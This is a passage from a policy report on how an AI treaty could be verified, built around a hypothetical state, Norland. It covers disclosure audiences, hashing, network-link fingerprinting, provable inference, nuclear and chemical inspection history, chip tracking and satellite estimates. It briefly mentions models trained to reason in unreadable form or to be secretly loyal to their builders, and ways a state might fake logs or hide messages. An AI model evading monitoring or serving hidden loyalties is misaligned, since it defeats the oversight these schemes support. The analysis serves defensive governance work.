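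Compute is therefore better used to decide which models a state must test than to replace the tests. States would submit a yes-or-no report for every run above 10^25 FLOP and for the smaller military models that the model clause already requires them to list.

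## Deciding who sees the declarations

Under the model clause, Norland sends its notifications and yearly declaration to the treaty's Secretariat, but the clause doesn't settle who else may read them. Both a neighbouring state and a criminal gang looking for a model to steal would like to know that the defence ministry's model can break into power grids.

### Five possible audiences

Norland could publish the whole declaration so that academics, journalists and rival companies can look for errors. It could instead share the declaration only with other member governments, but a document with that many readers rarely stays secret. If each of 190 governments independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking a document in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 85 per cent.

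If Norland exchanges declarations with a single rival, as under New START, fewer people read them. But that rival usually has the most to gain from Norland's secrets, and every other country learns nothing. Alternatively, a secretariat bound to secrecy could read everything and tell the members only its conclusions. Norland could also keep its records at home and open them only when another state challenges it. Most of its secrets would then never leave the country, though it might rewrite an awkward record before showing it.

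A treaty can choose a different audience for each part of the declaration.

### Why a body that keeps secrets receives more of them

Governments sometimes withhold information that would help their own case. In 1998 Brazil accused Canada of unfairly subsidising its aircraft industry, and Canada withheld much of the material that might have cleared it. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call this a *disclosure dilemma*. A government would gain from proving its innocence or someone else's guilt, but would suffer if the proof circulated widely, because others would adapt to it. During the Yugoslav wars, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, and Serb forces then destroyed the graves. Removing the sensitive details seldom solves the problem, because others then have little reason to believe what remains.

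Carnegie and Carson's solution is an international body that takes in the sensitive material, has its own experts check it, and publishes the conclusion without the details. The body needs secure storage, limits on which staff can open which files, and penalties for leaks. They say almost half of international organisations have a process of this kind.

Some of their evidence comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Until the early 1990s the agency mainly verified what members reported about themselves. After Iraq's secret weapons programme was discovered, it began accepting members' intelligence about one another, according to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of the book. Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, compared new data on these disclosures with every known case of proliferation.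 They found that when the agency got better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

Research on trade found a similar result. Governments often withhold company data that a WTO panel needs because they fear how competitors would use it. Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *International Trade*, found that after the WTO introduced safeguards for such data, governments supplied more of it and cooperation increased in the industries concerned.

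The trade evidence is closer to Norland's situation, because governments in those cases were handing over their own companies' secrets. In the nuclear cases, governments were mostly reporting on other countries and risked exposing only their sources. A Secretariat that keeps information confidential would therefore probably find it easier to get tips about Norland's undeclared sites than to get Norland to share its own military secrets. The nuclear result is also hard to attribute to confidentiality alone, because the agency gained wider inspection powers in the same decade.

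Carnegie and Carson found that bodies such as the IAEA and the WTO often protected sensitive information surprisingly well. But a Secretariat that held every country's AI secrets would be an exceptionally attractive target, and the states trying to break in would have AI models built for hacking. This is a good reason to give the Secretariat only the information it needs.

### What secrecy costs

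The usual objection to confidential reports is that they weaken public pressure. If only the Secretariat knows that Norland's ministry trained an undeclared model, Norland's parliament cannot question the minister about it and newspapers cannot report it.

Carnegie and Carson answer in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicity can also damage the rules it is supposed to protect, because it shows everyone how common cheating is and can make a violation look more threatening to other states. If the Secretariat announced that 12 of 40 members had hidden training runs, the other 28 might start hiding theirs. This is a fair argument for thinking about how to announce a violation, but a poor one for concealing widespread cheating, because the honest members would go on relying on a treaty that no longer protected them.

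Secrecy also favours governments with large intelligence services, because they can choose whom to expose. The United States gives the IAEA more intelligence than anyone else, and according to *Briefly Noted* this has led the agency to look harder at Iran than at American allies such as Pakistan. Secrecy can also leave members unaware of what their own organisation is doing. Hibbs (2012) reported in *Intel Inside* that specialists had spent a decade redesigning the agency's system of checks without explaining the changes to member states.

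Private settlements can hurt countries that take no part in them. Kucik and Pelc (2015), in *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, studied trade flows from all WTO disputes between 1995 and 2011, and argue that private talks let the parties strike deals at others' expense. Two AI powers could similarly agree to overlook each other's late declarations without Norland ever finding out.

A treaty can reduce these drawbacks by specifying what the Secretariat must publish. At a minimum, the public should learn which states filed on time, which declarations the Secretariat could confirm and how many questions remain open. Norland's parliament could then press the minister about an unconfirmed declaration without seeing its secret parts.

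### An audience for each item

Drafters can choose the audience for an item by asking what a hostile reader would do with it and how long the damage would last. The last column applies that test to Norland. Its entries are judgements that another government could reasonably dispute.

| Item | What disclosure buys | What it risks | Who sees Norland's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site location | Others can compare declared chips with buildings and power use | Sabotage and spying | The public, for the company's site and the rented one; only the Secretariat, for the defence site |
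| Chip count | Others can estimate how much Norland could train | Rivals learn its industrial strength or weakness | The public |
| Run size and dates | Warning of a new model; a check on the chip records | Thieves learn when a finished model will exist; rivals learn who is ahead | All member governments |
| Purpose | Reassurance, if others believe it | Exposes military plans | All members, for the company; only the Secretariat, for the ministry |
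| Algorithms | Outsiders can judge safety and see gains in efficiency | Rivals copy them and keep them | No one until a challenge |
| Model weights (the parameters) | Anyone could test the model | Anyone with a copy could run it and remove its safeguards | No one; the Secretariat holds a fingerprint |
| Test results | Others learn what the model can do | Targets learn what to repair; developers learn what works | All members see "yes", "no" or "uncertain"; scores stay closed until a challenge |

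Together, Norland's separate disclosures can reveal more than it intended. If it published its total of 200,000 chips and the figures for the company's site and the rented one, anyone could subtract to work out that the ministry has 30,000. Revealing that number would do Norland little harm. It would be more harmful if an electricity regulator's report let a reader find the one unexplained 40-megawatt customer. A single office should therefore check everything the government releases.

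Model weights are the only item that should stay closed to inspectors even after a challenge. If inspectors want to know what the model does, they can ask the ministry to run it in front of them.

### Plan A's declared sites

The AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, would make far more information public. In July 2026 it published Plan A, a detailed scenario for how the United States and China could agree to slow AI down. Without such an agreement, the group expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to arrive in 2030. In the scenario, the agreement delays it to 2040.

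Plan A puts AI computing in two kinds of declared data centres. Research sites can train models and run experiments, while the others serve the public and may only run approved models. Companies still own the research sites, but American and Chinese auditors, with monitoring devices, make sure that each company logs what it does there.

The logs go into two databases inside the research site. One holds the weights, some of the training data and other material that no person may view. The other holds the code, the prompts and the models' written reasoning. Anyone in the world may request material from the second database, and whatever leaves the site also goes into a public archive. Outsiders can also buy computing time and run their own experiments on unfinished models.

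To prevent theft, the plan limits all outgoing data to about one megabyte a second, and users bid for shares of that capacity. The trillion-parameter model that Norland's ministry trained would take up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A thief using the entire connection would need 23 days to send it out, and would have to disguise it as something else in a public archive. A training method fits in a few kilobytes, so the limit doesn't protect algorithms.

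The group considered four levels of openness and estimated what share of new algorithms would leak under the first three:

| Option | Who sees the research | What may leave the research sites | Share that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | Almost everything except weights and some data; weights go only to the sites that run them | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site | Reports that both governments have approved, weights, and the researchers themselves | About 47% |
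| Protected algorithms | Researchers and auditors who may not leave or send messages out | Weights only | About 14% |
| A halt to large-scale AI research | No one, since there is none | Chip declarations and inspection results | Nothing new to leak |

The group says that its members aren't security experts, and its percentages are very rough. But if the percentages are anywhere near right, filtering isn't worth the loss of public scrutiny, because almost half the algorithms would still leak through what researchers remember when they go home. Only confining the researchers would reduce leaks by much, and outsiders would then have to trust whatever the auditors inside decided.

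### Why the group prefers total transparency

The group's main reason is that it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. Officials today rely on employees of the companies they regulate for technical advice, because hardly anyone else knows the facts. Outside evaluators must specify in advance which facts they need, so they can miss a danger nobody thought to ask about. If the research were public, academics and competitors could find the flaws in a company's argument that its model is safe.

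Openness would also weaken companies' incentive to make their models harder to monitor. Suppose a laboratory could make its model more capable by letting it reason in a form that people can't read. Keeping the method secret would give the laboratory a lead over its competitors, but if they saw the method the same day, the laboratory would gain almost nothing from making its model harder to monitor.

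The group thinks total transparency would also make cheating riskier, since a cheat can't predict what thousands of strangers will look for in the logs. A company or government would find it hard to train a model that was secretly loyal to it. The group admits that companies might avoid safety research that could make them look bad, because they couldn't hide the results.

### What the critics say

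Some critics think open research would help the projects the agreement is meant to stop. If researchers published an algorithm efficient enough to produce dangerous AI on modest hardware, a secret project could use it without a data centre large enough to be noticed. These critics would restrict advanced research to vetted people, with Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Defenders of the plan reply that both governments would then have the algorithm, and either could run it without telling the other.

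Plan A protects against leaks mainly by limiting how many new algorithms anyone develops. A treaty that only requires disclosure lacks this protection. Norland's company would keep inventing methods, and total transparency would make each one available to any secret project. Under such a treaty, the table's more restrictive entry for algorithms is safer.

Another objection is that the plan lets governments see everything but doesn't specify how they would settle disagreements about what they see. In its scenario for 2031, a Chinese company discovers a promising way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi gives way. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that international agreements exist largely to replace that kind of bargaining with procedures,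 as the WTO's dispute settlement system is supposed to do.

The gap matters because Plan A's final sanction is so severe. Each country could destroy the other's AI data centres, but would lose its own. With nuclear deterrence, radar can show whether someone has launched a missile, but experts might never agree on whether a training method is dangerous. The plan's defenders answered that openness without a rulebook is still better than the present situation, and invited critics to propose a procedure. The critic replied, persuasively, that governments may refuse to sign if they can't see how a dispute would end.

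According to the same critique, China might not want the deal. The United States leads by perhaps eight months, and a confident rising power may not believe that such a gap could ruin it. The defenders concede that this would weaken China's motive but think it would strengthen America's.

Privacy is also a worry, because governments would gain physical access to nearly all AI use. Plan A would let services that keep no record of users' queries run on at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Services with partial privacy guarantees could use 100 million, and those with no guarantee 100 billion, so about one chip in a million would offer full privacy. The plan's defenders say it would still work with a much larger private share. Norland's declaration avoids most of the problem because it covers chips and training runs, not conversations.

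### Fingerprints of sealed records

Norland can keep a record closed and still let others check later that it hasn't been changed. A *hash function* is a formula that turns a file of any size into a short string, often 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Working backwards from the string to the file isn't feasible. The ministry could hash its training log for June and send the Secretariat only the string. If a neighbour challenged the log in October, the ministry would show it to inspectors, who would hash it again and compare the result with the string the Secretariat holds.

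A rival could guess a short record from its hash. If the ministry hashed only the number 30,000, a rival could hash every number up to a million within seconds and find the match. The ministry should therefore add a long random number to the record before hashing it, and reveal that number only when it opens the record.

Norland can also reveal one line of a log and keep the rest secret. It hashes each line, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until a single string remains. If the log has a million lines, Norland can prove that any one of them belongs to it by revealing that line and about 20 other strings.

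All this is standard cryptography that Norland could use now. But a fingerprint shows only that a record hasn't changed. If the ministry logged 20,000 chips when it had 30,000, the fingerprint would still match the false record.

### Monitoring a site's network links

One remedy is to have a device on the cables make the fingerprints, so that Norland can't choose what goes into them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for data centres with 100,000 chips or more. The device would hash everything that enters or leaves the site. The monitoring state would receive only the hashes, and Norland would store the data. After a challenge, Norland would send the relevant data to a separate secure facility, where computers would compare them with the hashes and check the work without showing the data to the monitoring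 state.

Neither government has to trust a chip that the other supplied. Norland can split the light in the outgoing fibre and check that only hashes leave. The device also alters the timing of the traffic and overwrites parts where Norland might hide a message, such as spare fields in the address information. It fills those parts with random numbers that the two sides generate together. Each side commits to a number before either reveals one, so neither can control the result.

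Storing the traffic is manageable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each piece of text a model sends carries about 200 bytes of packaging. If the ministry's model sent all 1.5 million tokens a second that its chips could produce, the packaging would total about 26 terabytes a day.

So far this is only a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. The device would also need guards or cameras to make sure the site had no hidden transmitter. Because it monitors what crosses the site's boundary, it would detect the results of secret work on their way out but might miss work whose results stayed inside. Re-running a computation exactly is also difficult, since AI chips don't always give identical results. Sites that Norland never declared would have no device.

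### Proving which model gave an answer

A state that reports test results may also need to show that the model it tested is the one it uses. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a free prototype for this purpose. Its developers included researchers at MIT, the Swiss university EPFL and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

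The operator first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. With each answer, it then supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. This proof shows that the model with the published fingerprint produced this answer to this question, and anyone can check it without seeing the weights.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. One H100 could prove about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a 1,024-token request took up 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it in about 20 seconds. Preparing the model took 39 minutes and was enough for about 16 million requests. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that VerInf, an earlier system, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same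 model. FlashProve would take about nine seconds.

Proving still takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as processing the same text with widely used software. If Norland's company kept 1,000 chips busy processing text, it would need at least 70,000 more to prove all of it. Proving one request in a thousand, chosen after the company had answered, would take fewer than 100 extra chips. If the company had secretly used another model for 5 per cent of its answers, checking 100 answers at random would have a more than 99 per cent chance of exposing it.

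FlashProve's technical limits are more serious. It handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than most real conversations contain. It works only on models that use part of their network for each token, so it couldn't handle the ministry's model if that model is dense. It hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and the time a proof takes might leak something about the weights.

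It also proves answers from a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the likeliest token, whereas ordinary services use decimals and some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version at every token. Norland's company would therefore have to change how it runs its models before it could prove anything about them. Anthropic doesn't maintain the code and hasn't announced plans to use it in its own products.

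Checks that need fewer resources are further along. MATS, a research training programme, lists a method that takes compact fingerprints of a model's internal calculations. The method needs only two tokens of output to detect, almost without error, whether an operator has substituted a compressed version of the model. The code is public and works with common software, but someone has to re-run the model to compare the fingerprints, which is awkward if the model is secret.

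Companies already use *hardware attestation*, as noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes. A chip signs a statement about the software it is running, using a key its manufacturer built in. That may satisfy a business customer, but a Chinese inspector at an American site would have to trust a key from an American company. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single way to establish such trust against a highly capable adversary.

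*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that participants at the verification workshop thought current methods could prove which version of a model is running. If so, Norland's ministry could lodge a fingerprint of the model it tested on 20 June and later prove that the same model was answering questions on a government network. It could not prove that it had no other version on another machine.

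## Checking that declarations are true and complete

A fingerprint would match a false record too, so inspectors still have to check whether Norland's declaration is correct and complete. Correctness is easier to check because the declaration shows where to look. Suppose the ministry lists 30,000 chips by serial number, but 1,000 of them are somewhere else. If inspectors ask to see 90 chips chosen at random from the list, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. They can't sample undeclared sites this way, so to check completeness they have to search the rest of the country. If they find nothing, they may have looked in the wrong places.

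### What nuclear inspectors missed

The IAEA can't follow every gram of nuclear material, so it looks for the loss of a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency traditionally aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within about a month, because a state could quickly turn it into a weapon. For low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment first, the goal is a year.

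Inspectors check the accounts with a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The answer is never exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. A plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could be wrong by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. A bigger weakness is that the sum includes only material the state has declared.

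Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear centre and found the declared material in order. After the war, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that Iraq hadn't declared and the earlier inspectors hadn't entered.

The agency did better in North Korea, which made its first declaration in May 1992. The government said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single experiment in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste and swabbed the equipment. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the proportions of the two show roughly when the separation took place. The samples pointed to several rounds of separation over about three years, and the waste didn't match the plutonium North Korea had shown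 the inspectors.

The agency then asked to visit two sites where it suspected, partly from American satellite photographs, that North Korea was storing waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had shown that the declaration was false, but they never established whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

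These two cases led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, an extra agreement states can sign with the agency. Signatories declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site where they are already working, and can take samples from walls and soil. If inspectors find no problems, the agency reports that it has found no indication of undeclared material, which is weaker than saying that none exists.

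An AI treaty could define a significant quantity of compute as the number of chips that could complete a notifiable training run before the next inspection. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, 40 per cent utilisation and yearly inspections, that is about 800 H100s. This figure would have to shrink as training methods improve, unlike the plutonium figure, which has stayed the same for decades. At the rate assumed earlier, the number of chips would fall from 800 to about 90 within two years.

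Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines what each of the agency's tools offers for AI. The sampling that exposed North Korea has no obvious equivalent, because plutonium leaves particles in waste for decades, while a training run leaves little more than electricity records and the model itself.

### Syria's missing sites

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, after a poison gas attack near Damascus. It declared 26 locations and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors the convention, verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. Other countries destroyed the declared chemicals that Syria shipped abroad.

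Syria's chemical weapons declaration was badly incomplete. Bashar al-Assad's government amended it 20 times without satisfying the inspectors, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). By May 2026 the OPCW had recorded 26 problems with it and resolved only seven. The other 19 involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might never have declared or that inspectors couldn't verify.

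Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government has cooperated. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that more than 100 further locations may have been part of the programme. If all of them were, the first declaration covered about a fifth of the sites. Inspectors had visited more than 20 of the suspected locations by late May 2026 and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions.

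In June, Syria added a production facility, two storage facilities and the hidden munitions to its declaration, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Two months later the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions it had confirmed destroyed since 2014, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. The search continues, and in early November a team found what was probably equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to OPCW director-general Sabrina Dallafior.

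For more than a decade, inspectors knew that the declaration had gaps but couldn't fill them. They made progress only when a new government handed over documents, let them interview former weapons experts and opened the sites. Even with that help, the work is slow. Inspectors visited their first 20 or so sites in about 14 months, including a pause for security reasons, and at that rate a hundred sites would take more than five years. Meanwhile, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site in the Aleppo area that Syria had reported to the OPCW. Inspectors therefore have to make sure that undeclared items stay in place after they find them.

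### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out four claims that inspectors would need to test. To check that a declaration is correct, they would test whether the state did the work it declared and whether that work followed the rules. To check that it is complete, they would test whether the state made no undeclared use of its declared chips and whether it has no undeclared data centre.

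A government that wants to cheat will falsify the claim that inspectors are worst at testing. If inspectors would catch a false log 95 per cent of the time, a secret job on declared chips 80 per cent of the time and a hidden site 30 per cent of the time, the government will build a hidden site. The chance of catching it is then 30 per cent, however good the other checks are.

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", each a set of similar methods that could in principle test all four claims. The layers are largely independent, so one can catch what another misses.

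| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features built into AI chips | The chip keeps a signed record of its own work | Early versions exist, but are probably not secure enough | Inspectors must trust the chip's maker, and may need it to replace insecure chips |
| Taps on network cables | A device samples the data passing between chips and compares it with the declared work | Needs research | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
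| Sensors for power and heat | Measurements show whether the chips did more work than the state declared | Needs research | Small amounts of work disappear in the error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can safely report a violation | Could start quickly | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start quickly | People may lie well |
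| National intelligence | Governments spy on one another | Already happens | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The most technically ambitious layers are the furthest from use. Chip security has a mixed record at best. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technology for protecting data on a chip. If a flaw is in the hardware itself, the owner may have to replace the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

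*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also found that most methods needed years of research. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one promising device, a secure processor attached to each AI chip, in less than two years. That time has passed, and Cankaya and colleagues' related device for monitoring a site's network links is still a design.

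More researchers are now working on the problem. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, by nacicankaya, describes an AI treaty verification workshop of about 40 people as the first of its kind. In May 2026, *AViD Workshop 2026* brought together over 100 researchers to discuss methods such as power sensors and repeating a developer's computations. In a 2026 discussion on the LessWrong forum, one participant suggested starting with checks on models in use and relying on later audits for training until better methods are ready. That order suits the current technology, but it would not suit a treaty about training runs, because those runs would at first be checked only afterwards.

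Harack and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, which is sensible because an inspected state may try to cheat. Existing chip features may be enough to check work that isn't very secret, but checking a defence ministry's models would first require much better data-centre security.

### Counting chips from the factory onwards

Scher and Thiergart would track chips through the supply chain rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Tracking is easier because few companies make advanced chips. Secret data centres are becoming harder to spot because developers are getting better at training one model across several smaller sites that need not stand out. If inspectors know where every chip went, they don't have to identify these sites by their appearance.

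The calculation used for nuclear material also works for chips. Suppose Norland had 120,000 H100-equivalents on its territory at the start of the year. Manufacturers report delivering 70,000 more, and Norland shows that it scrapped 4,000. It should then have 186,000, but it declares only 180,000, of which the company has 150,000 and the ministry 30,000. The 6,000 missing chips could perform about 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, more than seven times the notification threshold. But they might instead be on a ship, in a warehouse or in someone else's records.

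The sum depends on the opening figure, and chips sold before the treaty may have changed hands several times. North Korea's declaration had the same weakness, since inspectors had to reconstruct what had happened before they arrived. Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, using inspections, cameras and hard-to-fake identifiers. They think inspectors could trace many existing chips retroactively, but say this would be challenging.

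Such tracking can miss many chips, as American export controls show. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's compute and 3 per cent of the world's, and more than three times Norland's total.

Epoch combined two estimates to reach this central figure. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling. This gave about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales and added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers, which gave about 700,000.

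The two results are reassuringly close, but both rest on guesses. Epoch assumes that the authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of the smuggling, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, while a note puts the upper end at 60. At a detection rate of 10 per cent, the same detected cases imply eight times as much smuggling as at 80 per cent.

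One case in Epoch's data resembles the calculation for Norland. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 warrants questions but doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of those chips reached China.

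A treaty might do better than export controls have. Selling these chips inside China isn't illegal, so China has had little reason to help count them. If Norland joined a treaty, it would have to account for what entered the country as well as what its suppliers sent. That would help against private smugglers, but less against a government that wanted the chips for a secret site.

### Looking from above

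Satellites can find data centres without anyone's permission. A large one usually has three things that a warehouse lacks: rows of cooling units on the roof or around the building, a line of backup generators and an electrical substation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts turn pictures of these into an estimate of computing power:

power used by computers = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

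The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Analysts then divide by the power each chip and its server need, using the type of chip the owner was probably buying at the time. At a Google building in Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. Errors in practice have been smaller. Where Epoch had another estimate for comparison, the model's figure was between 77 and 118 per cent of that estimate, although Epoch had adjusted the model using the same data. Its analysis suggests that 80 per cent of its estimates of computing power demand fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Errors can be larger if analysts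 misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the model first gave an impossible 1.5 gigawatts because analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

If the site of Norland's company has 150,000 chips, an estimate that is off by up to a factor of 1.4 either way could be anywhere from about 107,000 to 210,000, and one off by up to a factor of two could be anywhere from 75,000 to 300,000. Satellite images could therefore show that Norland had left out the whole site, but not that the site held an extra 10,000 chips.

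Finding an unknown site is harder than measuring a known one. Epoch AI's database covers 96 data centres whose computers can draw a combined 15.1 gigawatts. Epoch estimated that on 3 December 2026 the database included 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. This share isn't a detection rate for secret sites, because Epoch concentrates on the largest data centres, mostly in the United States, and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024. A government with more staff and better satellites could find more.

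But Epoch's analysts also rely on building permits, company announcements and news reports, and a defence ministry trying to hide a site would publish none of these. Epoch acknowledges that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts, and Norland's defence site draws only 40. Some data centres also have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite pictures as a supplement to the six layers. The pictures may be most useful for helping inspectors decide which buildings to ask about.

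### Inside a declared site

Inspectors could start visiting data centres almost at once, according to Scher and Thiergart. They would count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras to show whether anyone removed equipment. Nuclear inspectors also compare buildings with their plans, including during construction, to check for hidden rooms. Norland could let inspectors do the same at the defence site while covering equipment unrelated to AI.

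Inspectors can learn almost nothing about what a computer is calculating by standing beside it, so they need the ministry's logs and a way to test them. One way is to repeat part of a training run. During training, the ministry saves copies of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors choose a short stretch of the run at random, start from the copy saved at its start, and check whether the logged code and data produce something very close to the next saved copy. The ministry's 90-day run used 64.8 million chip-hours, so repeating a thousandth of it would take 90 H100s a month.

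Neither side would trust the other's computers with this task. Baker and colleagues propose a small cluster that the inspecting side supplies and operates, inside a building where Norland controls everything that leaves. The cluster could then report little more than whether the work matched. Baker and colleagues warn that a state might be able to fake a training history that passes a simple rerun, so inspectors would need further tests of the data and code.

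Repeating declared work can't reveal work missing from the log, so inspectors also need to account for the remaining chip-hours. In its sample declaration, Norland listed 40 million chip-hours at the defence site as idle or broken. If those chips had been training a model at 40 per cent utilisation, they could have performed 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost six times the threshold. Power meters could test this, because idle chips draw much less electricity than busy ones. They could show that the site had used more electricity than its declared work required, but might not detect a few hundred chips doing undeclared work.

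*Summary*, a 2026 overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that inspectors with temporary access to samples of ordinary work could learn what its power use and network traffic look like, and might then recognise training from outside the building. MIRI cautions that such indirect methods are hard to protect against deliberate deception, especially as training methods change. It also says that limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips could make large training runs impractical while still allowing the chips to be used to serve users. A treaty that only requires disclosure wouldn't normally impose such limits, but Norland could accept them at a site it had declared as unused for training.

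### Employees who know

A secret training run needs people as well as chips. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and those lists probably leave out many data-centre staff and suppliers. If each of 287 people had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94 per cent. With only 20 carefully chosen people, it would be 18 per cent.

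Those people also need to know there is something to report. An engineer at Norland's defence site may assume that the ministry has declared her project. Baker and colleagues would let employees confidentially see some of what their employer has declared, so they can notice what is missing. They would also have inspectors meet staff regularly in person. If everyone attends, going to a meeting doesn't reveal who talked. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards could help too, but Norland would also need a law protecting staff from prosecution for revealing state secrets to foreign inspectors. The law could limit this protection to a few agreed questions, such as whether the ministry has an undeclared site.

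Interviews can expose a lie even when nobody intends to reveal it, because it is hard for a large group to tell the same false story. Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing better lie detectors, since governments could abuse them. Syria's experience gives only limited support for interviews, because the experts spoke after the government they had worked for had fallen.

These methods may weaken as AI does more of the work. A ministry that once needed 300 researchers might manage with 30, although it would still need people to build and maintain the data centre.

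National intelligence agencies can investigate without Norland's permission, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them rather than from its own inspections. Countries without strong agencies would have to rely on countries that have them. Their best protection may be that the United States and China each have a strong reason to expose the other.

### When every check finds nothing

Suppose a neighbour starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that Norland has a hidden site. Four checks follow: a count of chip sales, a satellite search, interviews and an intelligence review. Each would find a hidden site half the time, and none ever raises a false alarm. If all four find nothing, the neighbour can update its suspicion with Bayes' rule:

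chance of a hidden site = (p × m) / (p × m + 1 − p)

Here p is the initial suspicion and m is the chance that every check would miss a site that exists. If the checks are independent, m is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0625, and the suspicion falls from 10 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. If they always succeed or fail together, four checks are worth no more than one, so m is 0.5 and the suspicion falls only to about 5 per cent.

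Real checks would probably lie in between, but they may be closer to the second case than their variety suggests. A government able to obtain chips without leaving records is probably also good at disguising a building and choosing loyal staff. Suppose that no check would find the best-concealed 40 per cent of hidden sites, and that each check finds five in six of the rest. Each check still finds half of all hidden sites, but after four clean results the suspicion is 4.3 per cent, and a hundred more such checks would barely change it. A check that could find some of the well-hidden sites would be more useful than repeating the old ones.

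Initial suspicion also matters. A neighbour whose suspicion starts at 30 per cent would end at 2.6 per cent after four independent checks, or about 18 per cent if the checks fail together. Two governments with the same clean record in front of them can therefore disagree in good faith about whether to trust Norland.

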